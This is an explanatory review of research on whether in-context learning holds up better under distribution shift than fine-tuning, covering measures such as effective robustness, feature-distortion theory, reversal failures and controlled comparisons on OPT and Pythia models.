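# How robust in-context learning is to distribution shift compared with fine-tuning, and why robust training methods do not carry over to prompting

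## Distribution shift, fine-tuning and in-context learning

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each word that might come next. During pretraining, its developers run it over an enormous collection of text and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until its predictions are good. People usually adapt this general-purpose model to a particular job with examples of that job. They can use the examples to change the weights further, which is called fine-tuning, or leave the weights alone and put the examples in the prompt, the text that the model receives, which is called in-context learning.

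Distribution shift is the difference between the data someone adapts a model on and the data they test it on. The examples used for adaptation come from a particular source, such as one website or one year, and the model then has to work on data from elsewhere. Models often lose accuracy as a result, and whether the loss depends on the method of adaptation matters to anyone who uses a model outside the setting its examples came from.

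### One task, adapted two ways

To fine-tune a model to label film reviews as positive or negative, a developer collects, say, 5,000 reviews with their correct labels. For each review, the model assigns a probability to each label. The training program then computes a loss, a number that is large when the correct label got a low probability, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all the examples, an approach researchers call empirical risk minimisation (ERM). After a few passes through the reviews, the developer could delete them, because whatever the model learned from them is now stored in its weights.

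For in-context learning, the developer writes perhaps eight labelled reviews (the demonstrations) into the prompt, followed by a new, unlabelled review (the query). *A Survey on In-context Learning* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines the prediction as the candidate answer y to which the model gives the highest score f(y, C, x), where C is the demonstrations and x is the query. Here the candidate answers are "positive" and "negative". The model's weights do not change. A prompt can also contain an instruction and no demonstrations, which is called zero-shot use.

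Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, compare fine-tuning to a closed-book exam and in-context learning to an open-book one. Fine-tuning requires heavy computation once, during training, while a prompted model has to process its demonstrations along with the query.

"Fine-tuning" here means any procedure that changes a model's weights by training on examples. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes several versions. One adds a new output layer and updates every weight. Another keeps the model's ordinary text output and trains it to generate the answer. "Parameter-efficient" versions train only a small number of weights and freeze the rest. These versions may respond differently to distribution shift, and a comparison with prompting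 may involve any one of them.

### Kinds of shift

Statisticians treat each review x and its label y as a draw from a joint distribution p(x, y). Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, call test data in-distribution when this joint distribution is the same in training and testing, and out-of-distribution (OOD) when it is not. The joint distribution is the product of p(x), how likely each review is to appear, and p(y | x), how likely each label is for a given review. It can also be factored into p(y), how common each label is, and p(x | y), how likely each review is among those with a given label. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) classifies shifts by which factor changes.

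| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The inputs, p(x) | The label for a given input | The examples are by newspaper critics and the test reviews are social-media posts |
| Label shift | The label frequencies, p(y) | What reviews with each label look like | Half the example reviews are positive, but nine in ten test reviews are |
| Concept shift | The relation p(y given x) | Possibly the inputs | The site starts to count lukewarm reviews as negative instead of positive |
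| Sub-population shift | The mix of groups | The rule for the task | Reviews that name a certain director are nearly all positive in the examples, but not in the test |

Papers use different names for these shifts. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a taxonomy of experiments on generalisation in language processing, uses "label shift" for what the table calls concept shift. Tamang and colleagues use the term "semantic shift", which includes the appearance of classes absent from training, such as a fox shown to a classifier of cats and dogs. Checking which factor changes is safer than relying on the name.

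Concept shift differs from the other shifts because the same input can have contradictory labels in the examples and in the test, which makes it unclear what a good answer would be. The taxonomy's example is the phrase "it doesn't run", which is a complaint about software but praise for mascara. One remedy, which is easy to apply in a prompt, is to add the missing information to the input. Once the text states that the product is mascara, the two cases are different inputs, and the concept shift has become a covariate shift.

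The last row of the table matters most for what follows. Suppose a developer has 500 positive and 500 negative film reviews as examples, and a popular director's name appears in 475 of the positive reviews and 25 of the negative ones. The rule "positive if the name appears" is then right on 950 of the 1,000 reviews, even though it ignores what the reviewers thought. The name is a spurious feature, or shortcut, because it predicts the label in the examples but not in the test data. On a site where this director's films are mostly flops, the same rule could be right 10% of the time.

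Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, reduces the situation to a toy model in which every input has a core part and a spurious part. The core part determines the label everywhere, while the spurious part agrees with the label with probability p_e, which depends on the environment e. An environment is one source or setting of data collection, such as one hospital or website. In the example, p_e is 0.95 on the site that supplied the reviews and 0.1 on the other. The examples give evidence that the name is unreliable only when p_e differs between the environments they come from, such as 0.95 on one site and 0.6 on another.

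Strictly speaking, this is also a covariate shift, because the relation between the *whole* review and its label has not changed. The shift hurts only a model that relies on the one part of the review whose relation to the label did change.

Average accuracy hides such reliance. Researchers usually expose it by dividing the data into groups, where a group is all the examples that share a label and a value of the spurious feature. In the director example, there are four groups: positive with the name (475 reviews), positive without it (25), negative with it (25) and negative without it (475). The shortcut rule classifies every review correctly in the two large groups and incorrectly in the two small ones. Its average accuracy is therefore 95%, but its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group it does worst on, is zero.

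No method is robust to every possible shift, as Zhao shows with a short proof. Two versions of a task can assign opposite labels within a region of inputs that contains no examples, and agree everywhere else. The examples are then identical in both versions, so a learner that relies on them alone must produce the same predictor for both, and in at least one version that predictor makes errors in the region. Robustness therefore always depends on some assumption about how the test data relate to the data the learner has already seen.

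### Three distributions, and two meanings of "OOD"

Zhao's proof concerns a learner that has only the task examples, whereas a language model has also been pretrained. Its examples may all be about films, but its pretraining text probably included plenty of writing about mascara. Fine-tuning and prompting therefore both involve at least three distributions: the pretraining data, the task examples and the test inputs. A shift can occur between any two of them.

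The 2022 taxonomy separates these three stages, but for in-context learning it treats the set of training examples as empty and considers only the shift between pretraining and test. That is too coarse here, because demonstrations also come from a distribution, which may differ from the query's. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) test these two shifts separately in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*. They train small models from scratch on prompts made of inputs and outputs of simple mathematical functions, which lets them control every distribution. In some tests, the prompts differ from those in training, for example because the outputs contain noise. In others, the demonstrations and the query come from different regions of the input space.

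Both gaps can occur in the review task. If the prompt contains eight film reviews and the query is a mascara review, the query differs from the demonstrations, although pretraining may have covered both kinds of review. Suppose instead that the query is a ninth film review from the same site, but the label depends on whether the review has an even number of words. The demonstrations then match the query, but the model is unlikely to have met anything like the overall task in pretraining.

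Researchers use "out-of-distribution" (OOD) for two kinds of shift. For Awadalla and colleagues, the in-distribution data are SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, and the OOD data are fifteen other question-answering datasets, with passages from sources such as Reddit, Amazon reviews and medical articles. The OOD data must differ from the dataset used for adaptation, but they need not be new to the model. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) applies the term to tasks instead of individual inputs, so an OOD task is one outside the range on which a model was trained. A model could do well by one standard and badly by the other. Much of the apparent disagreement about the robustness of in-context learning arises because studies measure different kinds of shift.

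Even when the terms are clearly defined, it can be hard to tell whether a test is in or out of distribution. Developers seldom disclose exactly what a model's pretraining data contain, and Zhao warns that a model can look robust only because the benchmark resembles those data. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) notes that out-of-distribution data are less clearly defined for language than in other areas of machine learning, partly because it is hard to write down a distribution for natural language. Ghosh and colleagues avoid the problem by using artificial languages, in which they can change the grammar one rule at a time and know how far the test language is from the training language.

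### Measuring robustness

Absolute out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is the share of correct answers on the shifted test. A high score may reflect general competence rather than robustness, because models that are more accurate in-distribution are usually more accurate OOD as well. The drop in accuracy from the in-distribution test to the shifted one is also inadequate on its own, since random guessing scores about 50% on any balanced set of positive and negative reviews and so shows almost no drop.

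Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed effective robustness to deal with this. The procedure has three steps:

1. Test many ordinary models on both datasets and plot OOD accuracy against in-distribution accuracy.
2. Fit a line through the points, after rescaling each accuracy a to ln(a / (1 − a)), because the trend tends to be straighter on that scale. The line gives a prediction β for the OOD accuracy of a model with a given in-distribution accuracy.
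3. Subtract the prediction from the model's actual OOD accuracy. The remainder is its effective robustness.

Awadalla and colleagues applied the method to language models and fitted the line to fully fine-tuned models, so effective robustness became OOD performance above what the fine-tuned trend predicts. Suppose, for example, that fine-tuned models that score 80 in-distribution typically score 60 on the shifted test, while a prompted model that also scores 80 in-distribution gets 68. The prompted model's effective robustness is 68 − 60 = 8 points, although it still loses 12 points to the shift. "More robust" in this sense means that it loses less than a fine-tuned model with the same in-distribution accuracy would.

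In the same hypothetical example, a stronger fine-tuned model scores 90 in-distribution and 72 on the shifted test, exactly on the trend. The shifted test has four groups of equal size. The fine-tuned model scores 95, 90, 63 and 40 on them, and the prompted model scores 75, 72, 70 and 55.

| Invented model | In-distribution | OOD | Trend predicts | Effective robustness | Worst group, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
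| Fine-tuned | 90 | 72 | 72 | 0 | 40 |
| Prompted | 80 | 68 | 60 | 8 | 55 |

The fine-tuned model has higher absolute OOD accuracy, but the prompted model has higher effective robustness and worst-group accuracy. Absolute accuracy and effective robustness tend to favor different models when one model is much stronger in-distribution. Worst-group accuracy diverges from both when errors are concentrated in one group. It can also favor a different model than effective robustness does. For example, the prompted model could have scored 90, 90, 62 and 30 on the four groups, with the same average and the same 8 points of effective robustness, but a lower worst-group accuracy than the fine-tuned model.

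Which measure to use depends on the purpose. Accuracy on the shifted data matters most when choosing a model for that data, and worst-group accuracy also matters if failures in a small group would do serious harm. Effective robustness is better suited to studying whether a way of adapting models changes how shift affects them. It is not enough by itself because, as Taori and colleagues point out, an intervention could raise it while lowering accuracy on both the original and shifted tests. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) describes the ideal model as high on both effective robustness and absolute OOD accuracy.

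Effective robustness also needs a trend to measure against, and *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports that some shifts do not produce a linear one. The measure can also mislead when the models being compared were trained on different data. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) explain that a model tends to score lower on an "in-distribution" test that does not match its own training data. The low score reduces the predicted OOD accuracy, which makes the actual OOD accuracy look impressive. They instead base the prediction on several in-distribution tests, one for each source of training data. The same problem plausibly affects comparisons between prompting and fine-tuning. If the prompted model scores only 80 in-distribution because eight reviews were too few to convey one site's labelling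 habits, part of its 8-point advantage may come from that low score rather than from resistance to shift.

### The two disputes

Researchers disagree about whether a prompted model holds up better than a fine-tuned one when both are given examples from one source and tested on data from another. Those who think it does argue that fine-tuning ties a model too closely to its examples, whereas prompting preserves the breadth it gained from pretraining. Others reply that many of the comparisons were unequal, with models of different sizes, different numbers of examples or fine-tuning that stopped too early, and that the advantage shrinks or vanishes once the conditions match.

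The other dispute is over whether people who only write prompts can keep a model from relying on shortcuts or neglecting some groups by choosing and arranging demonstrations, or whether that protection has to come from the people who trained the model. Training methods for this purpose include reweighting, distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) and invariant risk minimisation (IRM), all of which change the objective that the model minimises as its weights are set. Writing a prompt doesn't set any weights or involve minimising an objective.

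## The case that prompting is more robust than fine-tuning

Pretraining exposes a language model to many kinds of text, including slang, product complaints and medical prose. The case for prompting is that fine-tuning the model on film critics' reviews could weaken its ability to handle the other kinds, because the loss on those reviews doesn't penalise changes that make the model worse at slang, for example. Prompting avoids this risk because it leaves the model's weights unchanged.

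### Why changing the weights could reduce robustness

In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) proved a version of this argument for simple linear models and tested it on image classifiers. They divide a model into a feature extractor, which turns an input into a list of numbers (its features), and a head, a final layer that turns the features into an answer. A developer can fine-tune both parts or use linear probing, which freezes the extractor and trains only the head. Like prompting, linear probing leaves the pretrained features unchanged, although it does train some weights.

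An invented example, simplified from theirs, shows what can go wrong. Suppose pretraining has produced one feature, ac + bs, which measures the total praise in a review. Here c is the amount of praise in critics' vocabulary, s is the amount in slang, and the weights a and b are both 1. The head multiplies the feature by a number v, so the model's score for a review is v(ac + bs). The correct score is twice the total praise, so v should be 2. All the task examples come from critics who never use slang, so s is always 0 in them.

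Linear probing starts with v at 0 and raises it to 2. The model then scores both the critics' reviews and slang correctly. Fine-tuning adjusts v, a and b together, each in proportion to how much it affects the error on the examples. Because s is 0 in every example, b has no effect on the error and stays at 1, while v and a grow until their product is 2. If the training steps are very small, a² − v² keeps its starting value of 1, so training ends at about v = 1.25 and a = 1.60. The critics' reviews get the right scores, but a unit of slang praise gets 1.25 × 1 = 1.25 instead of 2.

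Stopping training early would not help, because the score for slang is too low the whole time v climbs from 0 to 1.25. Kumar and colleagues prove that this holds more generally when the pretrained features are good and the shift is large. A better starting point for the head does help. If v is already 2 when fine-tuning begins, there is no error to correct, so fine-tuning leaves a unchanged. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend linear probing first, then full fine-tuning.

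On ten shifts between image datasets, full fine-tuning averaged 85% accuracy in-distribution and 59% OOD, while linear probing averaged 83% and 66%. The two-step method beat full fine-tuning by about 1 point in-distribution and 10 points OOD. Kumar and colleagues also found that fine-tuning had changed the features more for in-distribution images than for OOD ones, as the theory predicts. However, fine-tuning did better than linear probing OOD when the pretrained features were of lower quality or the two datasets were very similar.

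The theory does not apply directly to language models, because much of the damage in it comes from a head that starts out untrained, whereas a language model fine-tuned to write its answers as ordinary text keeps its pretrained output layer. Still, there is some evidence of a similar effect in language models. Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Finetuning in Language Models*, gave Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, pairs of whole numbers labelled "Baz" or "Rud" depending on which side of a straight line the pair fell. They used the same examples, in the same order, for prompting and fine-tuning.

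With 200 examples per label, the prompted and fine-tuned models were about equally accurate on new pairs. But activity in the fine-tuned model's middle layers had collapsed into two clusters, one for each label, while activity in the prompted model still varied with the numbers in the query. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters, weakened the collapse but did not remove it. Freezing the output layer did not prevent the collapse either, so changes to that layer can't be the whole cause.

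A model that has discarded everything about its inputs except the label would plausibly perform badly when the inputs change. But Confavreux and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational and did not show that the collapse causes failures under shift. The prompted model also had biases. It tended to treat the task as deciding which number was larger, and when the labels in the prompt strictly alternated, it gave every query the same label regardless of the numbers.

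Measurements taken during fine-tuning also support this case. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* tracked the effective robustness of image models after every pass through the training data. In pretrained models, it rose, peaked partway through and then declined. By the end of training, it had disappeared on ImageNetV2, a test set that researchers built by repeating the procedure used to collect ImageNet, a standard image dataset. Some remained on two other test sets, ObjectNet and ImageNet-R. Models that started from random weights never showed significant effective robustness, which suggests that it came from pretraining. Larger and more varied pretraining data produced a higher peak. At its peak, the best model correctly classified 237 of the images that every model in the reference collection had misclassified, or about 10% of them.

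Accuracy on the shifted images continued to rise while effective robustness fell, so this result does not mean that fine-tuning made the models worse on those images. Effective robustness fell because in-distribution accuracy also rose, and OOD accuracy did not rise enough to stay above the usual trend.

It is also unclear whether fine-tuning reduces robustness by overwriting features. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images and their captions, had high effective robustness on ImageNetV2 without any training on ImageNet. A linear probe on CLIP had none, even though it leaves the features intact. Reducing how much a model forgets its pretraining data did not help either. Fine-tuning an ImageNet model on CIFAR-10, a smaller image dataset, lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 69% to 39%. Mixing ImageNet pictures into the training kept accuracy at 63% but preserved no additional effective robustness.

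So on this shift, fitting the task data closely seems to reduce effective robustness whether or not the features change. This weakens the explanation based on damaged features, but not necessarily the case for prompting, because a handful of demonstrations may fit a model less closely to the distribution they come from than thousands of training examples do.

### When the text comes from a different source

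The main evidence for language models comes from Awadalla and colleagues (2022), who compared more than 350 question-answering models, with between 11 million and 175 billion weights, on SQuAD and the fifteen shifted datasets. Most of the models were fine-tuned on SQuAD in some way. Others received zero, one, or four random SQuAD examples in the prompt. The study scored answers by F1, which gives partial credit to an answer that overlaps with the correct one.

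The fully fine-tuned models followed a single trend, so a model's score on SQuAD largely predicted its average score on the other datasets. The trend was the same across architectures, and model size was not strongly related to effective robustness. The prompted models lay well above the trend, both with and without demonstrations. The best fine-tuned model, trained on the full SQuAD dataset, beat the best prompted one by more than 10 points on SQuAD, but the two scored about the same out of distribution.

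Awadalla and colleagues also varied the amount of fine-tuning data. They trained several GPT-style models on 16 to 1,024 examples and found that as the number of examples increased, performance on SQuAD improved but effective robustness decreased. This is perhaps their most persuasive evidence, because it compares each model with itself. If prompted models were more robust only because they were a different kind of model, we would have no reason to expect this gradual decline.

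Robustness also depended on the form of fine-tuning. Among models trained on few examples, those given a new output layer stayed close to the trend for fully fine-tuned models, while those that generated the answer with their existing output layer were more robust. This roughly fits the theory of feature distortion, since a new layer starts untrained.

Parameter-efficient methods such as LoRA, adapters and prefix tuning were neither more nor less robust than training every weight. This result fits the theory less well, because these methods should help if overwriting the original weights is the main problem. RXF and FreeLB, which aim to improve robustness by slightly altering the inputs during training, gave no noticeable benefit either, so none of these alternatives matched the robustness of a prompted model.

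The pattern did not hold on every dataset. On a fresh set of questions about Wikipedia articles, nearly all the models did about as well as on SQuAD, so there was little for prompting to improve. On SearchQA, which pairs *Jeopardy!* questions with web search results, only two large prompted models, GPT-J and OPT 175B, had extra robustness. This may be partly because the experimenters cut the query's passage to 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) for prompted models, which could remove the answer from a long passage. They also used only SQuAD as the source of examples, so it is unclear whether models adapted on, say, medical questions would behave the same way.

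Si, Gan and colleagues (2022) reported even larger differences in *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable*. They compared a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, two much smaller models from Google and Facebook. GPT-3 received 8 or 16 random examples from the data the smaller models were trained on. The tests covered text from new sources, slightly altered text, and examples in which a familiar shortcut fails. The table gives the results for RoBERTa, with F1 in the first row and accuracy in the rest.

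| Shift | RoBERTa, original test | RoBERTa, shifted test | GPT-3, original test | GPT-3, shifted test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New text sources (MRQA) | 81.6 | 62.1 | 79.8 | 77.2 |
| Adversarial alterations (AdvGLUE) | 91.7 | 51.7 | 84.2 | 69.3 |
| Small edits that change the answer (Contrast Sets) | 86.1 | 71.1 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI to HANS) | 89.1 | 77.1 | 77.6 | 75.3 |
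| Do two questions mean the same? (QQP to PAWS) | 89.0 | 39.5 | 83.5 | 73.7 |

GPT-3 started with lower accuracy than RoBERTa in every row but lost less on the shifted test. In the last two rows, the shortcut is word overlap: sentence pairs that share most of their words usually have the same meaning in the training data, but many such pairs in the shifted tests differ in meaning. The PAWS result is the most striking, because RoBERTa fell below 40% while GPT-3 stayed above 70%. On HANS, GPT-3 lost only 2.3 points, but RoBERTa was still slightly more accurate on the shifted test.

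For the new text sources, Si and colleagues also tried replacing the demonstrations with ones from the same source as the queries, but GPT-3 scored 77.2 either way. They suggest that the model used the demonstrations mainly to identify the task, and learned little from them about the kind of text to expect. If so, the mismatch did not hurt because the model had barely adapted to the demonstrations' source. This is an advantage when the model can already do the task, but may not be when it has to learn something new from the demonstrations.

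Neither of these comparisons isolates the effect of prompting. Si and colleagues limit their claim to smaller fine-tuned models, and a larger model might have held up better whether it was prompted or fine-tuned. Ghosh and colleagues object that Awadalla's group fine-tuned for only two to five passes through the data, which may have been too few. Model size is less likely to explain the within-model decline from 16 to 1,024 examples, but that result compares lighter fine-tuning with heavier fine-tuning rather than fine-tuning with prompting.

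### When the model has to reason from new information

More recent work in favor of prompting instead tests whether a model can draw conclusions that its examples imply but do not state. For example, a developer might give a model the sentence "The director of *Salt Harbour* is Ana Ruiz" and then ask which film Ana Ruiz directed. The kind of text stays the same here, whereas it changes when a model goes from newspaper reviews to social media. Evidence that a model can make such deductions should therefore not count as evidence that it can handle text from a new source, or vice versa.

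Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, ran the most careful of these tests. They worked mainly with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They either fine-tuned it on a set of documents or put the documents (a random eighth of them when the set was very large) in the prompt. So that pretraining could not supply the answers, they filled most of the documents with invented words. One reads "femp are more dangerous than glon", and the test is whether the model prefers the statement that glon are less dangerous than femp to the statement that they are more dangerous.

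The largest dataset describes 110 categories of animals and objects in 2,200 short articles. Its structure copies real relationships, but nonsense replaces the nouns, adjectives and verbs. "Dogs are mammals" becomes "gruds are abmes", for example, and "mammals are warm-blooded" becomes "abmes are rony". The tests include three kinds of deduction:

- **Reversals:** From "gruds are a type of abmes", the model should infer that abmes include gruds.
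- **Syllogisms:** From "gruds are abmes" and "abmes are rony", it should infer that gruds are rony.
- **Held-out categories:** The documents give only one fact about a category, namely which larger category it belongs to, and the model has to infer the rest.

Prompting and fine-tuning differed most on a separate dataset of fictional celebrities. The training text gives a name followed by a description, such as "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and the test gives the description and asks for the name. The model was almost always right when the whole dataset was in the prompt, but almost always wrong after fine-tuning. Researchers call this failure the reversal curse.

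The fine-tuned model's near-zero score partly reflects a learned preference for certain names, on top of a failure to reverse the facts. The test offered four names, so random guessing would score about 25%. The model did worse than that because it always chose names that had appeared as the output during training, and the correct names had appeared only at the start of a sentence.

A follow-up, *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen, 2026), largely removes this complication. The researchers fine-tuned the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash on the same kind of data, and added examples in which it had to output a random name from the dataset, to give it practice at producing all the names. They also had it write its own answer instead of choosing from a list. The fine-tuned model still failed, even with 16 attempts at each question, and prompting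 again did best.

Chaudhry and colleagues also mixed the model's original instruction and reasoning data into the fine-tuning to preserve its general abilities. The reversal failures therefore probably have a cause other than the feature damage that Kumar and colleagues describe. A model can retain everything it learned before and still be unable to use a new fact in a direction it was not trained on. It can read a fact in the prompt while working on the question, but it must first retrieve a fact stored in its weights, and the wording of the question may not be enough to trigger that retrieval.

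Lampinen and colleagues found a smaller advantage for prompting on the nonsense reversals about femp and glon, and the prompted model's accuracy dropped considerably when they replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense. Fine-tuning by itself did better than chance on the syllogisms and on reversals in the large dataset, where other facts in the articles could point to the same conclusion. Prompting still did better than fine-tuning on both, but it improved very little on held-out categories. With a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, prompting did worse than fine-tuning on some tests, including syllogisms. The case for prompting thus depends on a model that is good at using long prompts.

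Lampinen and colleagues then used prompting to improve fine-tuning. They asked a language model to rephrase and reverse individual sentences. They also gave it the whole dataset in a prompt and asked it to work out what followed from each document. They added the results to the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model then came close to the prompted one on the celebrity reversals, and in many cases beat it on the large dataset. The original documents already contained all the necessary information, but the added text stated it explicitly, so the model no longer had to deduce it when answering.

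The gap can therefore close if someone works out the inferences beforehand and adds them to the training data, so it is not a fixed limit on what weights can store. But the benefit applies only to the facts those inferences cover. Chaudhry and colleagues trained a model on two bodies of invented facts and added inferences about only one of them. The model improved on that one but not measurably on the other, which shows that it had learned more facts without learning to draw such inferences itself.

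They had more success when they trained the model to reason in writing before it answered, by rewarding it for correct answers. It could then recall one fact, write it down and combine it with another. This also worked on the second body of facts, which the reasoning training had not covered. On syllogisms from the first body, the model performed about as well as it did with the documents in its prompt. Pure reversals, in which no chain of other facts leads to the answer, remained hard. The model's best strategy was to list names it remembered, recall each one's description and check whether it matched. That beat plain fine-tuning but fell well short of prompting. Proponents favor prompting for this kind of task largely because a model with the documents in its prompt doesn't need to guess names.

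*Deeper Insights Without Updates* (Yin, He and colleagues, 2024) extended the argument from facts to patterns. The paper used problems with a hidden simplification, such as a long arithmetic expression in which most of the terms are multiplied by zero. A model can do all the arithmetic or use the zero to skip most of it. The other tasks involved reading code, evaluating logical formulas and working out relations between objects. Seven open models, with roughly 0.5 to 7 billion weights, received up to 32 demonstrations in a prompt or 1,600 training examples for fine-tuning.

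Prompting beat full fine-tuning for all seven models on code, relations and logic. On the relations task, for example, Mistral-7B scored 90.9% with a prompt and 72.5% after fine-tuning. On arithmetic, fine-tuning beat prompting for four of the seven, often by a wide margin. Qwen1.5-7B scored 89.3% after fine-tuning and 67.9% with a prompt.

Some of the fine-tuning clearly went badly. Qwen1.5-7B scored 71.9% on the logic problems before any adaptation and 41.7% after training on 1,600 of them. The models saw each training example only once, which Ghosh and colleagues say is too little training for a fair test. Yin and colleagues explain the result differently, arguing that prompting changed the model's internal method of solving the problems more than fine-tuning did. This is hard to reconcile with the original argument for prompting, that fine-tuning changes the model too much. If the tuned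 models changed too little, longer training might have helped.

Yin and colleagues also tested one model, Qwen1.5-1.8B, on problems outside the range of its examples. The arithmetic examples, for instance, had at most ten terms. The table shows the model's accuracy in percent. In the last column, the demonstrations also come from the new range.

| Task | Fine-tuned, same range | Fine-tuned, new range | Prompted, same range | Prompted, new range | Prompted, demonstrations also from new range |
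|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 89.9 | 32.1 | 63.4 | 34.5 | 62.3 |
| Code | 53.7 | 34.2 | 58.2 | 44.2 | 51.7 |
| Relations | 21.3 | 0.1 | 35.6 | 12.3 | 34.5 |
| Logic | 66.3 | 0.1 | 68.1 | 24.7 | 71.4 |

Prompting scored higher than fine-tuning on all four tasks in the new range, but only by about 2 points on arithmetic, where fine-tuning had been far ahead before the shift. The fine-tuned model scored 0.1% on logic, much worse than guessing whether a formula is true or false, so it may have stopped giving answers in a usable form. The prompted model still lost more than 40 points on logic, and recovered them only when the demonstrations matched the new problems.

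Si and colleagues, by contrast, found that matching the demonstrations to the queries made no difference. This is probably because GPT-3 could already answer questions about a passage and had little to learn from the demonstrations, whereas Qwen had to infer the hidden pattern from the prompt. A prompted model seems to be least sensitive to the source of its demonstrations when it has little need for them.

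## The case that the two are equally robust when compared fairly

Si and colleagues found that GPT-3 lost less accuracy under shift than RoBERTa, but the prompted GPT-3 was about 500 times larger than the fine-tuned RoBERTa. RoBERTa had also trained on whole datasets, whereas GPT-3 saw 8 or 16 examples. In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) accept the result for those two models but argue that it does not generalize to prompting and fine-tuning as methods. They add that Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned no model larger than 1.5 billion weights. Larger models tend to cope better with shift however people adapt them, so a huge prompted model could be more robust than a small fine-tuned one even if the method made no difference.

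The BOSS benchmark shows how much the comparison depends on the choice of models. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, built it from five tasks, each with one original dataset for adaptation and three shifted ones. They chose shifted datasets that differed from the original in meaning and source and caused large drops in accuracy. They fine-tuned T5-3B, a Google model with 3 billion weights, on the full original datasets and prompted several larger models with examples from the same datasets. The table averages the scores over each task's three shifted datasets.

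| Task | T5-3B, fine-tuned | LLaMA-7B, prompted | text-davinci-003, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of reviews and tweets | 58.7 | 52.3 | 73.7 |
| Detecting toxic comments | 64.8 | 47.8 | 68.3 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 51.9 | 30.3 | 53.2 |
| Finding names in text | 46.6 | 0.6 | 48.5 |
| Question answering | 52.9 | 41.8 | 60.6 |

On every task, the fine-tuned model does better than prompted LLaMA-7B and worse than prompted text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3. So whether fine-tuning or prompting looks better depends on which prompted model is tested. Yuan and colleagues recommend fine-tuning when the test data match the examples and prompting a large model when they don't. But they warn that nobody knows which of these public datasets were in the large models' pretraining data, so the models may already have been trained on some of the "shifted" text.

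They could not settle the matter by prompting T5-3B itself, because it did no better with demonstrations than with an instruction alone. Comparing the two methods on a single model requires one that can learn from demonstrations as well as from fine-tuning.

### The same model and the same 16 examples

Mosbach and colleagues used OPT, a family of models from Meta that share the same pretraining data. They gave models of seven sizes, from 125 million to 30 billion weights, 16 labelled examples each, either in the prompt or for fine-tuning, and repeated everything with ten random draws of examples. The fine-tuned models made 40 passes through their examples. They answered "Yes" or "No" through their existing output layer, so the two methods differed as little as possible apart from the change in weights.

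The shifted tests were HANS for models adapted on MNLI and PAWS-QQP for models adapted on QQP, the paraphrase dataset. Si and colleagues used the same two tests to catch reliance on word overlap. Here, only the word-overlap part of HANS was used, and it was also run on models adapted on RTE, another dataset that asks whether one sentence follows from another.

Fine-tuning can produce several saved copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and the developer must pick one to use. The table shows how far fine-tuning was ahead of prompting on HANS, in percentage points, for models of the same size. The first two columns of results are for the checkpoint that did best on in-distribution data, and the last two are for the one that did best on HANS.

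| OPT size | RTE, picked in-distribution | MNLI, picked in-distribution | RTE, picked on HANS | MNLI, picked on HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 350M | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1.3B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2.7B | 3 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| 6.7B | 12 | 9 | 15 | 12 |
| 13B | 11 | 8 | 14 | 11 |
| 30B | −2 | 0 | 6 | 10 |

Prompting did not protect against the word-overlap shortcut here. When prompted, the 13B model scored just over 70% on MNLI, about as well as the 30B model, but barely beat the 50% expected from guessing on HANS. After fine-tuning, the 13B model was about 3 points less accurate on MNLI and 8 points more accurate on HANS. This reverses the pattern in the question-answering experiments of Awadalla and colleagues, where fine-tuned models were more accurate in-distribution but lost that advantage under shift.

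At 30B, prompting started to work on HANS, and the gap closed. With checkpoints picked in-distribution, the two methods were about level on HANS on average, and prompting was 6 points ahead on MNLI. These averages don't really support the paper's conclusion that fine-tuning beat prompting at this size both in-distribution and OOD. The two methods are fairly described as similar for the largest models, and fine-tuning wins only if the developer can use HANS to pick the checkpoint.

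Tests on another model family, Pythia, support the case for fine-tuning more firmly. Mosbach and colleagues adapted five model sizes, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on RTE. When they selected checkpoints using in-distribution data, fine-tuning's margin over in-context learning on HANS was 2, 5, 0, 8 and 6 points, from the smallest model to the largest.

Increasing the number of training examples from 16 to 128 also improved the larger OPT models on HANS, while the smallest improved only in-distribution. Awadalla and colleagues found that effective robustness fell as they added examples. The two findings are compatible because accuracy on the shifted test can rise while in-distribution accuracy rises faster. Both studies also found that fine-tuning with a new output layer did worse than using the existing one, and that LoRA did about as well as training every weight.

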